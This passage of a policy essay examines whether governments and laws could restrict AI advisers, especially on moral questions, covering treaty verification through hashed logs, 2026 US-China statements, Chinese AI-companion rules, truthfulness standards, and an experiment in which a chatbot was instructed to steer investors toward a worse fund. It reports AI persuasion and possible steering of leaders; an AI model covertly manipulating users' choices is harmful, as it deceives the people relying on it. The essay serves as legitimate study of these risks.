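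The effect of enmity probably carries over too, since a government that could live with its rival's success has less reason to take risks to prevent it. The effect of the number of competitors carries over less well. In the model, only the winner's safety matters, because the losers never finish their AI. But governments that fall behind still have advisers, and a government misled by its AI can start a war even if it isn't in the lead. More countries would then mean more leaders whom an AI might steer, even if competition made none of them less cautious.

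Two of the model's assumptions fit advisers badly. It assumes the race ends once, whereas governments keep taking advice and can tighten a restriction again after seeing what happens. It also has no treaties, so it cannot show whether one would hold. But it does suggest that treaty inspectors should check whether the other side is keeping the restriction and learn as little as possible about how good its AI is, because a treaty partner needs to know about caution and the dangerous knowledge in the model is about capabilities.

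### What inspectors could check

Arms control works best with large objects. Under New START, a treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons until February 2026, each side could inspect the other up to 18 times a year. Data centres are also hard to hide, because satellites can photograph them and they use a lot of electricity. But a president's conversation with a chatbot may involve one phone and last ten minutes. Anyone can download a capable open model and run it on their own computer without telling any company.

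To verify a ban on open-ended advice, inspectors would have to establish that a leader had not received any directly from an AI. Even then, the leader might have heard an AI's arguments from someone else. Because cheating would rarely be detected, only a very large penalty would deter it, and few governments would agree to one.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a discouraging precedent. It banned weapons that a country can make in ordinary-looking buildings, and it had no inspections. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it and then secretly built up the largest biological weapons programme in history.

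Rivals could still check some narrower promises. They could agree on rules for official deliberations, for instance that no open-ended adviser takes part in a cabinet meeting and that every briefing paper names the AI systems its authors used. Powerful people can accept such limits for a few days, as cardinals do when they give up their phones and stay cut off from the outside world until they have elected a pope. But keeping advisers out of a meeting would not undo the influence of the months officials had already spent with them. A foreign inspector could hardly sit in the room, so rivals could observe compliance only indirectly, and a country's own parliament or auditors are better placed to enforce the rules.

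Logs would give inspectors more to work with. Suppose a government records every conversation with its official adviser. Each evening it runs the day's log through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short code, and sends the code to its rival. The code reveals nothing useful about the log, but any later change to the log would produce a different one. Months afterwards inspectors could pick conversations at random and check that the records match the codes. If a share $v$ of the conversations break the rules and inspectors read $k$ of them, their chance of finding at least one violation is

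$$1-(1-v)^k.$$

With violations in 2% of conversations and a sample of 100, that is about 87%.

Few governments would let a rival read what their leaders ask. A neutral reader, perhaps a program both sides had examined, could check the conversations and report only whether any broke the rules. The larger problem is that the codes show only that nobody has altered the log, not that it is complete. A minister could break the agreement by asking improper questions at home without recording them, and the calculation would be unaffected.

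A government will sometimes let an outsider monitor its AI use, even for classified work, as the Pentagon does with OpenAI. Because the model runs on OpenAI's cloud, the company can see uses that Anthropic could not. But OpenAI is a supplier with security-cleared staff, and the Pentagon could replace it. China would not accept OpenAI's word that American leaders were keeping a restriction, and the Pentagon would not let Chinese inspectors check.

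Two rivals might instead share an adviser. Their engineers could build or examine it together, agree on what it may output and check that both governments run identical copies. Each side could then see from usage figures that the other consulted it, but not whether the other relied on it. However, an unnoticed flaw in a shared adviser would mislead both governments in the same way.

Governments already share a restricted adviser made up of people, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Founded in 1988, it assesses climate science for its member states and aims to inform policy without prescribing it. Governments approve its summaries line by line. It has lasted for decades among countries that disagree about much else, perhaps because they can still get recommendations elsewhere. Even so, the United States announced in January 2026 that it would withdraw.

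### What rivals have signed

The agreements governments reached in late 2026 are much vaguer than any of these schemes. In September, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). When they met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) notes that Trump afterwards spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that the Chinese account included a call for AI to stay "always under human control".

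The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more specific, saying Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

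*Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) also quotes Bessent as saying that the understanding had nothing to do with competition between the two countries. If both governments see it that way, they may have agreed because neither thought it was giving anything up. Joe Biden and Xi made a similar but narrower statement in 2024, about human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

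On 21 November, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that this took 13 years of discussion. Experts now have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed five years of work towards a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Rules for AI advisers would probably be harder to agree on, because advice is far harder to define and inspect than weapons.

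The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September, is a set of voluntary commitments between the American government and AI companies. (The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI.) In December the White House said that six companies, including OpenAI and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic is one of the six, even though the Pentagon still excludes it. The accord does not bind any foreign government, but auditors familiar with AI companies would be useful to anyone who later wanted to certify a shared adviser.

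None of these agreements covers advice on values. The promises about human control would allow the kind of steering that worries Wei Dai and Beth Barnes. Suppose a general asks an open-ended adviser whether to bomb a port, finds its argument convincing and gives the order. A human has made the decision, as Bessent's version requires. Rules that keep a human in charge make it more important who or what persuades that human, but the governments that want such rules have so far not regulated that persuasion.

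### Would a state want its rival's leader steered?

This record supports a strong case for pessimism. The United States would not let a supplier keep two narrow limits that the company had no technical means of enforcing. The US president opposes global rules, and no inspector could check which advisers a leader consults in private. Restrictions would also come under most pressure in wartime, when bad advice can do the most harm. In April the Washington appeals court declined to suspend Anthropic's exclusion. The court weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. A government that restricted its own AI advisers could expect its generals to make the same argument.

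Leaders have selfish reasons not to want an AI to steer them. A president who worries about being manipulated would restrict the adviser even without a treaty, whatever other countries did. Autocrats may worry most, since they have spent their careers keeping anyone around them from becoming too influential.

Pentagon officials already have a version of this worry. In the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, Michael's memorandum warned that the military would be operating a "black box" controlled by a hostile party, perhaps with hidden biases. By the time the case reached the California judge, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, so any danger of hidden biases in Claude also exists in its replacements. Yet the Pentagon responded by changing suppliers and demanding fewer limits. It evidently thought of manipulation as something a disloyal company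 does, not something that might come from a loyal company's training methods, as Barnes expected. Leaders who see the danger that way will want advisers they control, and those advisers need not be restricted.

Whether states have a shared interest in restricting AI advisers is less clear, because it depends on how a country is affected when an AI steers its rival's leader. The country gains if the AI persuades that leader to spend research money on monuments, but everyone loses if it persuades a leader with nuclear weapons that an attack is coming. In the 1960s American officials openly described the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt similar ones, which would benefit the United States even if it could not inspect them. Restricted advice about launching nuclear weapons could spread in the same way, especially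 since launch decisions go through official procedures that a government can control.

A country has more to fear from a rival's moral reflection than from its monuments, but less than from its missiles. It has little to fear, for some years at least, if an AI talks its neighbour out of caring about future generations. It has more to fear if the neighbour concludes that its own values should prevail everywhere. Both governments would want to prevent the second outcome, but they would have to agree on this before an adviser told either of them otherwise.

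## Can the law require restricted advice?

A government can regulate the companies that sell AI to its own citizens. If it required all of them to restrict their advisers, none would lose customers to an unrestricted domestic rival. The closest existing laws address other dangers. Some forbid manipulative techniques, while others forbid a whole category of advice or a type of relationship between the AI and its user.

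### Laws on manipulation, therapy and dependence

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative and deceptive AI. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) points out that the ban applies only under demanding conditions, because a regulator has to show both impaired decision-making and significant harm. A regulator might manage this if a chatbot had tricked pensioners out of their savings, but it would be much harder if a chatbot had talked its users out of caring about future generations. The users would insist that they had heard good reasons, and the harm would be decades away. The regulator would also face the problem, raised by Wei Dai, that nobody knows how to distinguish manipulation from useful discussion.

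A 2025 Illinois law restricts a whole kind of AI advice, therapy. Such a rule is easier to apply than a ban on manipulation, because an inspector only has to establish what the AI was doing, not how it did it. But moral advice lacks the clear boundary that therapy has as a recognised profession. People raise moral questions when they ask about practical matters, such as whether to report a colleague or move a parent into a care home. A ban on moral advice would cover much of what people ask any adviser, unless lawmakers defined morality so narrowly that the ban missed most of the moral advice that matters.

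In April 2026, five Chinese government bodies issued rules for AI services that imitate a person's character and way of talking to provide continuing emotional interaction. The rules took effect on 15 July. According to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*, they target emotional dependency itself, regardless of what the chatbot says.

The Japanese law firm City-Yuwa published a full translation of the rules, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Providers may not pander to users so much that they induce dependence or addiction and damage users' real relationships. They may not psychologically manipulate users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests, or make replacing human contact a goal of the service. They must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and must let them leave without the chatbot trying to prolong the conversation.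 Children may not have virtual partners or relatives.

These rules address a risk that limiting an adviser's output would not remove, because a facts-only adviser with a charming voice and a good memory could still gain the misplaced trust that Beth Barnes feared.

Lawmakers may find the exemptions more useful than the prohibitions. The rules do not apply to customer service, question answering, work assistants, education or research if the service involves no continuing emotional interaction. Providers of other services must complete a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). A company can avoid these assessments by keeping its adviser impersonal. A legislature that wanted restricted moral advisers could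 similarly impose heavy duties on advisers that console and recommend, and light duties on those that supply facts or ask questions.

Financial law already does something similar. Greubel and colleagues explain that under MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, a chatbot that uses an investor's circumstances to recommend buying a particular fund is generally giving investment advice. The firm behind it must then act in the client's best interests, manage its conflicts of interest and assess whether the fund suits the client. So regulators can work with a legal line between recommending and informing, though it helps that a client's losses can be measured in money.

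### How companies and users responded in China

The fines in the Chinese rules are tiny. A provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The maximum is 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, for violations that endanger life or health and cause actual harm. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao had 26 million monthly users in May 2024, according to the news site Sixth Tone, so the largest possible fine would have been less than a hundredth of a yuan per user. Regulators can also order a provider to shut the service down, which is a stronger penalty. App stores must check that companion apps have completed their assessments, and must remove those that break the rules.

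The large companies acted before regulators could punish them under the new rules, and so before they knew how strict enforcement would be. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*, reports that Tencent removed custom characters from its assistant Yuanbao in June, and that Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen announced in early July that they would remove theirs by the 15th.

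They also removed more than the rules required. Users had built not only companions with these features but also tutors and work assistants, and the rules exempt education and work. Doubao attributed the change to "product function adjustments", and it may also have had commercial reasons. But it had hosted over 8 million custom characters two years earlier, and separating the exempt ones from the regulated ones would have been expensive and risky.

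A vague law on moral advice could have the same effect. A company unsure which moral answers were legal might refuse all moral questions, as Google did for years with political ones. The law would then remove the open-ended adviser without producing a restricted one.

Some of the displaced users didn't accept the loss. ByteDance offered to move Doubao characters to Maoxiang, its sister app for AI characters and stories, but the two apps' servers aren't connected, and users doubted that the characters would be the same. Fortune (2026) describes people uninstalling the apps in protest, uploading their chat histories to other apps to revive their partners, and urging one another to call the authorities. Many Chinese people also suspected that the government had an unstated motive of raising the birth rate. These accounts come largely from social media and don't show how many users found a substitute,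 how many gave up and how many never minded.

A restriction on moral advice would probably provoke fewer protests than a restriction on AI partners, because losing an adviser hurts less than losing a partner. But it might arouse more suspicion. If people believe their government took away their AI partners to get them to have children, they will also wonder why it wants to control what an AI may tell them about right and wrong.

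People who want an unrestricted adviser can also use a foreign provider or a downloadable model. The Chinese rules do not mention foreign providers, and Latham & Watkins think the rules are unlikely to apply to them. Downloadable models are even harder to regulate, because someone who runs one at home has no provider for a regulator to fine and needs no app store.

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) argues that a government can regulate the organisations that control capable AI systems while there are only a few of them. Once there are many systems, some developers will not share the norms behind the law, others will serve customers who want to break it, and some will operate beyond its reach. The best remaining option may be what the paper calls walled gardens, such as an app store that admits only systems meeting a standard.

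Capable open models are now common, so a mandate today would have to work in the second situation. It could still determine which adviser most people use, since few will bother to run their own. A mandate could therefore secure survival in use, but it could do much less for reliance, because the people most eager for an AI's moral opinion are the most likely to look for an AI that will give one.

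### Which rules could an inspector test?

*Truthful AI* proposes a standard for individual statements. AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that AI of the time could have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. Evans and colleagues rejected a rule against harmful statements because tracing the harm is expensive and people who have been deceived may never know it. They also doubted that a rule against insincerity would be enough, since it would reward developers for building systems that sincerely believe whatever is convenient to say.

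An AI that sells hats might tell customers that the hats block almost all ultraviolet light when they block only UVB, one part of it. An adjudicator can ask other AI systems built for similar purposes the same question. If most give a more accurate answer or reply "I don't know," the sales system was negligent. Evans and colleagues suggest that one kind of institution could handle such complaints and another could certify systems before release.

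This works less well when experts disagree. On disputed questions, such as how minimum wages affect employment, Evans and colleagues would treat overconfident claims as negligent and allow nearly any claim with suitable caveats. They note that some strict versions of the standard would stop an AI from confidently saying that God does or doesn't exist.

By the same reasoning, an adviser could not state flatly that future people matter as much as living ones. It could argue for that view at any length if it said that the view was its own and that many thoughtful people disagree. The standard would therefore limit how confident an adviser sounds more than how much it influences people. In the experiments by Landes and colleagues, a recommendation influenced people even when it came with no real reasons, so a caveat might not weaken its effect much.

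An adviser can also mislead without saying anything false, by choosing which truths to mention. Evans and colleagues suggest that users ask the system questions such as whether a trusted third party would judge its last statement misleading. A system that never states negligent falsehoods has to answer truthfully or decline, and declining would also warn the user. This won't help users who already feel well advised and so don't think to ask.

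In *Project ideas*, Lukas Finnveden, who earlier co-wrote *Truthful AI*, tentatively suggests some laws against bad persuasion. Two of them would cover only AI content that political campaigns pay for and that a system produces in real time. They could require the system to give a source for every claim, or to take the same position with every user. Finnveden thinks it is plausibly a good thing if this makes engaging campaign bots hard to build. A third idea is to ban or hinder payments from one organisation to another for changing what the recipient's chatbot says.

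The table adapts these ideas to moral advice, together with the rule against recommendations discussed earlier.

| Rule | What an inspector could check | Steering that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| A source for every factual claim | Whether the source exists and supports the claim | A one-sided choice of well-sourced claims |
| The same position for every user | Whether the verdict changes when only the user's declared opinions change | Pushing everyone in the same direction |
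| No paid influence | Contracts, accounts and the operator's instructions to the model | Bias that nobody paid for |
| No negligent falsehoods | Whether comparable AI systems would have recognised a claim as probably false | Misleading truths and verdicts with caveats |
| No recommendations | Whether a reply tells the user what to do or think | Loaded questions and selected facts |

Requiring sources would do little to check the moral part of an argument, because a citation can prove that a philosopher held a view but not that the view is right. The requirement might even make it easier to steer users, because a long list of references looks impressive.

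The consistency rule is more promising because an inspector can apply it without deciding who is right. Suppose an inspector sends an adviser the question of whether a country should set aside 2% of its income for people not yet born. The inspector poses as 200 users, 100 of whom mention that they care most about the distant future and 100 that they think politicians worry about it too much. If the adviser says yes to 60 of the first group and 40 of the second, the gap is 20 percentage points. The standard error of that gap is

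$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.4}{100}+\frac{0.4\times0.6}{100}} \approx 0.07,$$

or 7 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. An automated inspector could send thousands of messages and detect much smaller gaps, which would make this a sensitive test for sycophancy.

The consistency test suits only some moral advice. An adviser that gives its own opinion should not change it to please the user, but one that helps people work out what their own principles imply should give different answers to people with different principles. A law would have to apply the consistency rule only to the first kind, or it would outlaw one of the more useful things a restricted adviser can do. The test would also fail to catch an adviser that led a whole country to the same mistaken conclusion.

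### Would disclosure be enough?

A lighter law would let advisers say what they like but make them disclose who is behind the advice. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has generally required companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. That doesn't reveal whose interests the AI serves, so Greubel and colleagues tested a stronger disclosure in an experiment where one choice was plainly better than the other.

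In the main part of the experiment, 2,100 people played investors. Each first decided how much to put into an index fund in each of six periods, an amount $x$ between 15 and 100 units. They then had to choose between two providers of the same fund. One took 2 units from every payment and 9% of the final value, while the other took 6 units and 3%. Since both tracked the same index, market growth multiplied both results equally, and the first provider was better whenever

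$$0.91\,(x-2) > 0.97\,(x-6), \quad\text{that is, when } x < 66.7.$$

Above that amount, the second provider was better regardless of market performance or the investor's attitude to risk. Participants could work this out, but it wasn't obvious.

Some of them could ask a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which the researchers had instructed to promote one of the two providers, chosen at random. One group heard only that it was an AI adviser. Another heard that it came from their bank, and that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on their choice. A third group consulted a human participant who they knew earned a commission. Without any advice, 63.7% chose the better provider. The table gives the percentage who did so in each group with advice.

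| Source of advice | Better provider promoted | Worse provider promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, no interest disclosed | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot, bank's interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Human, commission disclosed | 80.1% | 48.8% |

When the chatbot promoted the worse provider, disclosing the bank's interest raised the share of good choices by 0.8 percentage points, with a standard error of 4 points. That effect is indistinguishable from zero, though the experiment could have missed a benefit of perhaps 8 points. Even a benefit that large would leave most of the chatbot's 29-point influence in place. People knew just as much about the human advisers' interest, but those advisers swayed them only about half as much. In a smaller additional test, this gap narrowed but did not close when the human advisers said they worked in finance.

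However, investors learned from the disclosure only that the bank had a stake in their choice, not which provider would earn it the bonus. They could distrust the chatbot in general, but they could not tell which recommendation to suspect. A label reading "the bank earns more if you choose this fund" might work better. But Greubel and colleagues cite an experiment by Salvi and others in which persuasive chatbots steered people towards sponsored products, and explicit disclosure of the sponsorship did not significantly reduce the effect.

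Disclosure would be even weaker for moral advice. A bank knows what it earns from each fund and can declare it. But if training on users' approval has led an adviser to favour comfortable moral conclusions, nobody has a hidden interest to declare, and the company may not know about the slant.

Participants did not reliably recognise bad advice either. They gave the chatbot with no disclosed interest an average satisfaction score of 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better provider and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. As Greubel and colleagues suggest, a regulator could use a drop in average satisfaction like this to decide which systems to inspect, but few people would notice the difference in their own case.

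Their main remedy is a screen for dominated recommendations. If two products offer the same benefits and one never pays less, a firm should not recommend the other without recording a reason specific to the client. Part of this idea carries over to ethics. Let $v_i(a)$ measure how well option $a$ serves the $i$-th value that a user has declared. An adviser should not recommend $b$ if some available $a$ satisfies

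$$v_i(a) \ge v_i(b)\ \text{ for every } i, \quad\text{and}\quad v_i(a) > v_i(b)\ \text{ for at least one.}$$

Suppose a donor cares only about saving more lives and spending less money. One programme saves 120 lives for £1 million, and another saves 100 for £1.2 million. Anyone can verify that recommending the second would be a mistake. But if the first programme saves people alive today and the second spares a larger number from suffering a century from now, neither is better in every respect. Most moral disagreements are like this, so the screen would prevent some blunders but wouldn't address the central questions.

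The fund experiment may be more useful for testing rules. Finnveden suggests testing whether a proposed rule makes it hard for an AI to persuade people of falsehoods, and how much the rule reduces the AI's value for honest purposes. A researcher could repeat the fund experiment with a chatbot that must cite sources, or one that may calculate but not recommend. A good rule would shrink the 29-point loss from bad advice while preserving most of the 24-point gain from good advice. Lawmakers would then have to assume that what works for fund fees also works for moral questions, which have no agreed right answers to test against.

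### Who decides what an adviser may say?

The same article of the Chinese rules that forbids psychological manipulation also forbids content contrary to "socialist core values" and "historical nihilism", the Communist Party's term for accounts of history that undermine its own. Another article requires training data to conform to the core values. So the officials who protect users from manipulation also decide which moral conclusions an AI may support. An adviser that helped someone conclude, through sound reasoning, that conscience matters more than loyalty to the state could get its provider into trouble.

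A democratic government would face a similar temptation, though it would act less directly. A facts-only rule gives power to whoever decides what counts as a fact. In a dispute over abortion, for example, someone has to decide whether an adviser may state when a foetus can feel pain, and with how much confidence. Evans and colleagues worry that politicians would appoint sympathetic judges to the body that makes these decisions, and that its early mistakes would become precedent. They suggest having several such bodies, or decentralised ones modelled on Wikipedia, that rule on evidence rather than their own past decisions. They would also let an AI make a statement that the adjudicators would probably consider false, as long as it says so first. They consider it a warning sign if a rule forbids an AI from expressing certain opinions, however carefully it qualifies them.

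The Chinese ban fails that test. A rule against all moral recommendations might pass, since it treats every opinion alike, but it could still do harm. In 1800, a rule requiring balance and forbidding a verdict would have made an adviser present the cases for and against slavery without saying which was better.

Restrictions on speech can also spread beyond the country that imposes them. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a test of ten commercial AI models by the Meta Oversight Board, a quasi-independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. The board tried seven kinds of politically critical request, including pamphlets, limericks and reasons to join a protest. For a user based in Australia, the models were much more likely to criticise the authorities in places such as Japan, Chile and Britain than in countries that punish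 such criticism, like China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. Anthropic's Claude would write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles but not against the king of Thailand.

The board could not determine what caused the bias. The models may have absorbed it from their training data, or companies may have weighed their legal risks. Political pamphlets also differ from moral advice, and the totals combine ten models that may have behaved quite differently. But if training data is part of the cause, a government that restricts what AI may say about morality at home could also limit what it tells people abroad, even if the law never mentions them.

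Liberty is at stake even if the government acts in good faith. Evans and colleagues point out that a standard for AI leaves people free to say whatever they like, and think this limits the danger to society's ability to consider new ideas. But freedom of expression also protects listeners. An adult who wants to hear the best argument against eating meat, and then argue back, loses something if the law permits an AI to supply only nutritional data, because the philosophers' books still available to her can't answer her objections.

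This loss counts especially against a law meant to protect moral reflection, because people reflect on arguments, and MacAskill wanted AIs to supply them. Lawmakers should have good evidence of harm before taking those arguments away. They do not yet have it for everyday assistants, because eight weeks of covert slanting moved voters little in the experiment by Velez and colleagues. The case for a law would be stronger for advisers that people consult on moral questions for months, but nobody has measured the effects of those advisers.

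A law could avoid most of these objections by requiring companies to offer a restricted adviser alongside the open-ended one. This would guarantee that a restricted adviser exists without taking the open-ended one away from anyone. But people might not use the restricted one, since the Tennessee pupils mostly ignored a tutor that was one click away.

The law could instead apply the mandate only to official deliberation. Finnveden suggests that a government could require the AI it uses to be neutral and honest, and have a non-partisan body verify this. The model for this is the Congressional Budget Office, which Congress created in the 1970s so that it would depend less on figures from the president's staff. A parliament could go further and require an adviser that supplied evidence and pointed out contradictions but gave no verdict. A committee drafting a law on long-term debt would consult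 this adviser, as would a citizens' assembly discussing what the country owes to later generations. Members could still use any AI they liked outside official deliberation, and so could the public.

This answers the liberty objection fairly well, because the state would be limiting its own sources of advice, not its citizens'. During sessions, it also avoids the problem of downloadable models, because a clerk can see what is being used. But the protection would be small, since most of a society's moral reflection happens outside parliament.

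Such a rule would need support from parties that distrust each other. Finnveden argues that people can more easily agree to trust an AI-based method before they know which side its answers will favour, and that the chance to agree may disappear once they know. A restricted adviser might preserve that chance for longer. If it never says whether the country should borrow less for the sake of future generations, neither party can cite its verdict as a reason to get rid of it, though both will still argue over which facts it selects.

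## Could restricted advice be made attractive enough to last?

A parliament can impose a restricted adviser on its own sessions, but almost everyone else would have to want one. They might want it because they trust it more than its rivals, or because they know they would otherwise rely on an adviser too much. A provider might also find it worthwhile to earn their trust, or loosen the restriction until few people mind it.

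### Reputation and timing

One reason Finnveden gives for launching a trustworthy adviser early is that trust takes a long time to build, so whoever fills a niche first may keep a semi-permanent advantage over later rivals. One of Finnveden's examples is GiveWell, a charity evaluator that people trust because it publishes its research in enough detail for outsiders to check.

The other reason, already mentioned for parliaments, is that people accept a method more readily before they know what it will conclude. In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Finnveden explains that people who believe their own views expect a good method to confirm them. Suppose two parties disagree about borrowing, and each is 70% sure that a careful adviser would take its side. If each counts support as a gain of 10 and contradiction as a loss of 10, each expects $0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times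 10 = 4$ from consulting the adviser, so both agree to do it. Once the adviser answers, one party has lost 10 and has a reason to call it unreliable. A party that has already praised the adviser in public would find that harder to do, so Finnveden wants people to go on record early.

Neither argument favours restricted advisers in particular. Open-ended chatbots already have the head start with the public, though a restricted adviser could still be first in a niche, such as supplying figures to citizens' assemblies. People may not reward a good record, since participants in the experiments by Landes and colleagues deferred just as much to an adviser they had seen fail.

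A record also helps only if people can tell reliable advisers from those merely advertised as reliable. Ben Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, hopes that trusted AI advisers could help humanity avoid catastrophe, but worries about "truth-washing". Many groups will have an incentive to say their AI is truthful, and it may be too difficult to tell whose AI really is.

Suppose that one adviser in five is truthful and that all of them claim to be. The claim then tells a buyer nothing. If an auditor passes 90% of the truthful advisers and 30% of the others, the chance that an adviser with a certificate is truthful is

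$$\frac{0.2\times0.9}{0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.3}\approx 0.43.$$

Even a fairly good audit would leave the buyer more likely wrong than right.

A restricted adviser has a small advantage here because any user can see whether it makes recommendations, though nobody can easily tell whether it selects its facts fairly. Forethought proposes a test that would help, in which evaluators measure whether people answer questions about a topic better or worse after discussing related matters with the AI. If they systematically do worse, the AI may be misleading them, even if everything it told them was true. However, the test requires questions with known answers, which moral questions lack.

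### Fifty years of advice without recommendations

The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), another of Finnveden's examples, is a restricted adviser staffed by people. It estimates what bills would cost and does not say whether to pass them. In *Testimony on oversight of the Congressional Budget Office*, its first director, Alice Rivlin (2018), called her insistence on not making recommendations her most important contribution to the office's nonpartisan credibility. Finnveden cites a survey in which more than 30 economists agreed, and none disagreed, that the CBO's forecasts had been credible for both parties' proposals, given the assumptions it must make by law.

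It is less clear that quality kept the CBO in its place. Philip Joyce (2021) writes in *The Role of the Congressional Budget Office in a Modern Congress* that the CBO's forecasts of the whole budget have had influence mainly when Congress wanted to reduce deficits, and less in the two decades before 2021. Its cost estimates for individual bills, about 600 in a typical year, have had influence consistently. Both come from the same respected office, but Congress requires the cost estimates and uses them to enforce its budget rules. The CBO gives a single figure for each bill, even though the true cost is uncertain, mainly because Congress could hardly enforce a limit against a range.

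Procedure made lawmakers pay attention to the CBO's estimates in advance. President Obama had said that he would not sign a health bill that added to the deficit, so the drafters of the Affordable Care Act shaped many provisions around the estimates they expected. The quality of the estimates also mattered, because Congress could have weakened the CBO if it didn't believe them. Rivlin credits congressional leaders, especially on the Budget Committees, with protecting the CBO because they needed sound numbers.

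In June 2025 the Senate showed how a majority can keep such an adviser and still avoid its answer. Republicans wanted to extend tax cuts that were due to expire, and the CBO published estimates of the whole bill against two baselines. The bill added nearly $3.3 trillion to deficits over ten years when measured against existing law, under which the cuts would end, but reduced deficits by $508 billion when measured against a baseline that assumed the cuts would continue (Deseret News, 2025). The majority used the second baseline over Democratic objections. John Thune, the majority leader, argued that the law leaves it to the Budget Committee to assess a bill's budgetary effects (Congressional Record, 2025).

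The CBO therefore survived and was still used, but the majority relied on it only after choosing the question it would answer. A government could treat a facts-only moral adviser the same way, for example by asking how a policy would affect people alive today but not people born later.

The CBO's cost estimates can also influence policy, despite its rule against making recommendations. Joyce points out that a health programme can look expensive because the people it saves go on to use more government health care. Lawmakers who redesign the programme to lower its estimated cost may make it worse.

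Procedure seems to have been the more dependable support for the CBO, but most people have no equivalent. Congress can require an estimate before a vote, but nobody has to consult an adviser before deciding what they owe their grandchildren. The CBO also never had to replace open-ended advice. Members of Congress hear from lobbyists, colleagues and their own staff, and they find the CBO's figures useful partly because those other advisers disagree.

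### What a provider gains from being trusted

Most users of a restricted adviser would probably consult an open-ended one too. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, model what this does to the first adviser's incentives. A client starts with an estimate $m$ and receives advice $a$. With probability $p$, the client also asks a personal AI, which answers $b$. The client then takes a weighted average, in which the initial estimate has a weight of 1, the adviser $w$ and the AI $v$:

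$$D_{\text{alone}}=\frac{m+wa}{1+w},\qquad D_{\text{with AI}}=\frac{m+wa+vb}{1+w+v}.$$

The adviser can predict what the AI will say but does not know whether the client will ask it. The adviser chooses $a$ to bring the client's decision as close as possible to a target $g$, which may be the truth or whatever suits the adviser.

Suppose the adviser wants a client to give 2% of income to causes that help future generations, and the client already leans towards 2%. The personal AI recommends 5%. Let $w$ be 1, $v$ be 2 and $p$ be one half. If the adviser honestly recommends 2%, a client who also asks the AI ends up at 3.5%. If the adviser recommends 0.8%, that client ends up at 3.2%, but a client who does not ask the AI ends up at 1.4% instead of 2%. The adviser still does better on average by recommending 0.8%, because the average squared error falls from 1.125 to 0.9.

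This result is uncomfortable because it holds even if 2% is the right answer. Competition gives a well-meaning adviser a reason to exaggerate in the opposite direction, which harms the clients who trusted only that adviser. An adviser limited to checkable output can't exaggerate as easily.

Liu and Sinchaisri also consider an adviser that must state its target honestly, so that $a=g$, but can pay to be trusted more, for instance by getting a certificate or adding explanations. Its expected squared error is

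$$L(w)=(1-p)\frac{(g-m)^2}{(1+w)^2}+p\,\frac{\big[(g-m)+v(g-b)\big]^2}{(1+w+v)^2}.$$

Raising trust from $w$ to $w'$ is worthwhile if the adviser gives up no more than $L(w)-L(w')$ to do it, measured in the same units as the error. In the example, raising $w$ from 1 to 3 cuts the error from 1.125 to 0.5, so the adviser should give up at most 0.625. If 80% of clients consult the AI instead of half, this limit rises to 1.

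More competition can weaken the incentive to invest in credibility. Suppose the client starts at 4% and the AI says 1%. For clients who ask the AI, these two errors cancel out and the decision is already 2%. Extra trust then helps only those who do not ask, so the threshold falls from 0.375 to 0.15 as the share who consult the AI rises from 50% to 80%. A restricted adviser's provider has most reason to invest in credibility when open-ended rivals are making its clients' decisions much worse.

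The model suits a hospital or a public body, which cares about what its clients decide. A company that earns money when people use its chatbot has a different aim, and could lose customers to a more talkative rival even if those customers made excellent decisions. The model also assumes that clients never suspect the adviser of slanting its advice. If real clients did, a provider that they could see was unable to slant its advice might gain an advantage. But clients who believe that their personal AI knows private things about them give it more weight, which makes the adviser's task harder and would be a serious handicap against a chatbot that remembers years of private conversations.

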